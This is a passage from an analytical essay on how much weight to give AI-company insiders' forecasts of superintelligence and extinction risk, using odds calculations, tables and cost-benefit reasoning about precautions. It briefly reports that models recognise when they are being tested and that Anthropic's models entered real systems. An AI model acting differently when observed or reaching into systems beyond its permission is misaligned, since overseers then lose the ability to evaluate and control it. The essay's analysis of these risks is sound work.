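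A company's actions are better evidence of what it believes than its essays are. OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some of their training, which presumably cost them something, though outsiders can't tell how much. If either company kept a profitable model off the market for a year for safety reasons, the claim that its warnings are marketing would look much weaker.

Marketing probably affects what executives emphasise in public more than what researchers believe. The evidence against a marketing motive is strongest for the people who resigned. But even if a worried researcher is sincere, that doesn't correct for selection bias in who joined the company.

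### Why many insiders are not many witnesses

A calculation with illustrative numbers shows how much testimony should change someone's mind. Suppose a reader gives a forecast a 20% chance of being true, which means odds of one to four. An insider then supports the forecast, and the reader thinks this testimony is twice as likely if the forecast is true as if it is false. The testimony therefore doubles the odds to two to four, or a probability of 33%.

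Five independent witnesses of the same quality would double the odds five times:

1/4 × 2⁵ = 8

Odds of eight to one are a probability of 89%, so a forecast that began as unlikely would now be very likely.

Five colleagues who have read the same internal data are much less convincing, because misleading data would mislead all five. Once the first has described what the data suggest, the other four add only what they know or have worked out for themselves. The probability stays at 33% if they add nothing, and reaches 42% if each raises the odds by another 10%.

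| Who supports the forecast | Odds multiply by | Probability that it is true |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1 | 20% |
| One insider | 2 | 33% |
| Five colleagues who only repeat the same data | 2 | 33% |
| Five colleagues, four of whom each add a little of their own | 2.9 | 42% |
| Three independent insiders | 8 | 67% |
| Five independent insiders | 32 | 89% |

The people who supported Coxon fall between these cases. They came from three rival companies, which have different internal data. But Coxon had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, and Anna Wang at both Google DeepMind and Anthropic, so the companies are not fully separate. The companies also use similar methods and watch the same public tests. Sarma and colleagues warn that AI companies and forecasters share social circles and incentives, which can lead them to make the same mistakes. The nine insiders on Zeteo's list therefore probably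 deserve more weight than one witness but less than three independent ones.

An anonymous survey of a representative sample would be more useful than a longer list of volunteers.

Incentives also make each insider's forecast less informative. For example, a chief executive might have a 90% chance of predicting that superintelligence will arrive soon if it will, and an 80% chance of predicting it if it won't. The prediction then multiplies the odds by only 1.125, so a reader who had put the probability at 20% would raise it to about 22%.

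By the same reasoning, the view of someone with different evidence or opposite interests counts for more. METR's team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration at Anthropic, so its conclusion deserves more weight than the same conclusion from Anthropic's sales staff. If a well-known sceptic joined a leading company and changed his mind after seeing its unreleased models, that would probably be more informative than the agreement of five more people who had never doubted.

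When insiders who are colleagues and have seen the same data forecast very different dates, much of the difference must come from their assumptions, so secret data may matter less to a forecast than outsiders think.

### Which claims deserve the most weight?

People tend to judge well when they can see the relevant facts and soon find out whether they were right. Sarma and colleagues describe a forecasting tournament from 2011 to 2015, sponsored by a US intelligence research agency, which identified people and methods that substantially outperformed simple baselines. The organisers could identify them because they scored forecasts on questions with clear answers.

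Knowledge of a subject is a poor substitute for this kind of feedback. In a 2015 analysis of 95 predictions about AI timelines, cited by Sarma and colleagues, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala found that experts' forecasts were "indistinguishable from non-expert predictions and past failed predictions". Most of those experts had nothing like the measurements available inside AI companies today, so current insiders may well do better. But they still can't learn from past mistakes about when superintelligence arrives, because it hasn't arrived yet.

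Feedback, access to evidence and the number of uncertain steps suggest the following order.

| Type of claim | Feedback | Insiders' access to evidence | Uncertain steps | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What a model did | Almost immediate | Excellent, through logs and direct observation | Few | High |
| What products will do within about a year | Within months | Good, since the models may already be in training | Some | Fairly high |
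| When superintelligence will arrive | None so far | Partial, through internal trends | Many | Low for a specific date |
| How likely extinction is | None that anyone could use | Poor | Most | Very low for the number itself |

Coxon told Mills that models recognising when someone is testing them is "just a daily fact of working with these AIs", which he was in a good position to know. He also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, and since he was publicly attacking the company, he had little reason to invent something in its favour. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, accepts Coxon as a witness to what people at OpenAI and Anthropic were thinking, but considers some of his other claims speculative or outside his expertise. Marcus thinks journalists rarely make this distinction.

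A log of what a model did deserves more trust than an explanation of why it did it, even a first-hand one. Anthropic, for example, correctly reported that its models had entered real systems, but later withdrew its first explanation as too generous.

Insiders' near-term forecasts of products deserve the second most weight, because companies partly control their own releases and have a good record of predicting them. A company's forecast of how quickly customers will use a product deserves less weight, because that depends on people outside the company.

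Predicting a date for superintelligence requires many more guesses. An insider may know exactly how much faster research is going this year, but the date still depends on whether the acceleration continues, to what extent computing power limits it, and whether skill at software and mathematics carries over to everything else. Small differences in the growth rate move the date by years. Sarma and colleagues rate specific dates as a weak signal and the general movement towards earlier dates as a strong one. These ratings describe how consistent and independent the signals are, not how accurate they are. If an insider's expected date has moved from 2035 to 2029 because of new internal results, the six-year change probably deserves more attention than the new date.

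A probability of extinction depends on all of those steps and on what happens after superintelligence arrives. City AM reported that Hubinger stressed that the risk from current models was still low and that he was worried about superintelligence. His estimate of more than 10% therefore includes a forecast of when superintelligence will arrive and guesses about whether researchers will solve alignment first and what an unaligned system would do.

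Nobody can check these estimates afterwards either, because if humanity survives the next decade, 0.1% and 10% will both look reasonable. Sarma and colleagues note that specialists and superforecasters in the 2022 forecasting tournament still disagreed substantially about AI risks after months of structured discussion. Nolan reports that Amodei puts the probability of AI destroying humanity between 10% and 25%, and Zeteo notes that Geoffrey Hinton called 10% a reasonable estimate. These figures are similar, but that may be because the people who give them have discussed the subject with one another for years, and because 10% is a natural number to pick when someone means "unlikely but serious".

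Hubinger's statement in the post that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence deserves much more weight than the probability he gave. He leads alignment science there, so he would almost certainly know if such a plan existed.

Giving little weight to a high estimate doesn't make the risk negligible either. Suppose a reader gives a quarter of the weight to an insider who estimates 10%, and three-quarters to a sceptic who estimates 0.1%. The weighted average is about 2.6%, which is 26 times the sceptic's figure. To bring the average below 0.2%, the reader would have to give the insider only about 1% of the weight. It is hard to be that confident that someone is wrong about an event nobody has observed.

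### How to act when the date is uncertain

Governments often prepare for events that will probably not happen. Ó hÉigeartaigh told Barfield that if there were a chance of aliens arriving by 2030, or of another giant pandemic, people would spend some time planning for it. Sarma and colleagues likewise point to military planners, who prepare for plausible, dangerous situations without first agreeing on how probable they are.

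The argument for preparing early is that being unprepared could do much more harm than preparing too soon. A precaution is worth taking if its cost is less than the chance that it will be needed multiplied by the harm it would then prevent. For example, two imaginary precautions would each prevent 100 units of harm if superintelligence arrived by 2030, and none if it arrived later. A government team that tests frontier models costs the equivalent of two units, so it is worth having if the chance of early arrival is above 2%. A long ban on new models costs the equivalent of 40 units, so it is worth having only if that chance is above 40%. People who put the chance at 10% and 30% should both support the team and oppose the ban, even though their forecasts differ a lot.

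The weak point in this calculation is the estimate of harm. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that if the assumed harm is large enough, almost any precaution looks worthwhile. They point out that badly designed rules can have large hidden drawbacks. Such rules may favour big companies that can afford lawyers, make it harder for anyone else to develop AI, or stop people from using it for defence. Nobody can count the inventions abandoned because of a rule, so these losses are easier to overlook than a vivid disaster.

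False alarms also reduce trust. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, an article for the British campaign group Pull the Plug, argues that repeated warnings leave people unsure what to believe and draw attention away from everyday harms such as copyright theft. Jones also writes that there is no evidence of recursive self-improvement. A month later, METR published its findings on Anthropic, which are at least evidence that AI is speeding up AI research, though people still play a large part in that research. But Jones's worry about trust doesn't depend on this claim. If officials tell the public that superintelligence will arrive in 2027 and it doesn't, people may ignore a better-founded warning in 2030.

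A government that warns of a danger can protect its credibility by stating the probability clearly from the start. If it announces a 20% chance, it has told people that the event probably won't happen, so a quiet year doesn't make it look foolish. It can also choose precautions that are useful in the meantime. For example, staff who know how to test models can look for discrimination and security flaws while they prepare for larger dangers.

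Mowshowitz thinks a plan is bad if it needs more time than an arrival in 2027 would allow, or if it assumes that the crucial events happen in 2027 and has no fallback. This rules out both doing nothing until experts agree and preparing only for the earliest date. The same applies to personal decisions. A student who leaves university because superintelligence seems two years away is risking a career on one forecast. Finishing the degree while learning to use AI well makes sense for a much wider range of dates.

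Different policies also need different warning signs. Sarma and colleagues recommend basing security measures on what models can do, since a model that can help design a dangerous germ is a concern before anyone sells it. This requires officials to test models before release. Help for workers can wait for evidence that people are losing jobs or wages, but governments need to set up new unemployment insurance and retraining programmes in advance because they take years to build. Funding for research and technical skills should continue regardless of the forecasts.

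Sarma and colleagues suggest two observations that should make people reconsider a slow timeline: AI completing software projects that take several weeks on its own, and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. Neither has clearly happened. METR's 27-hour horizon is well short of two working weeks, or 80 hours, but at the current rate of growth AI would reach 80 hours, at a 50% success rate, around May 2027. Anthropic's figure of 26% for August is about half of the second threshold, although the company measured something slightly different.

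Past experience gives some reason to doubt that governments will react when AI crosses these thresholds. Sarma and colleagues note that AI has passed professional exams and mastered tests that were expected to stay difficult for years, and that no single achievement changed policy much. They prefer regular reassessment to automatic responses because officials can't specify every important threshold in advance. That works if progress is gradual. If the shortest forecasts are right, officials may have only one or two chances to reassess, and many larger preparations would not be ready in time. Sarma and colleagues therefore recommend starting with what governments can do quickly. Collecting the dates when companies start using new models internally, for example, would take far less time than building a new regulator and would be useful even if superintelligence were decades away.
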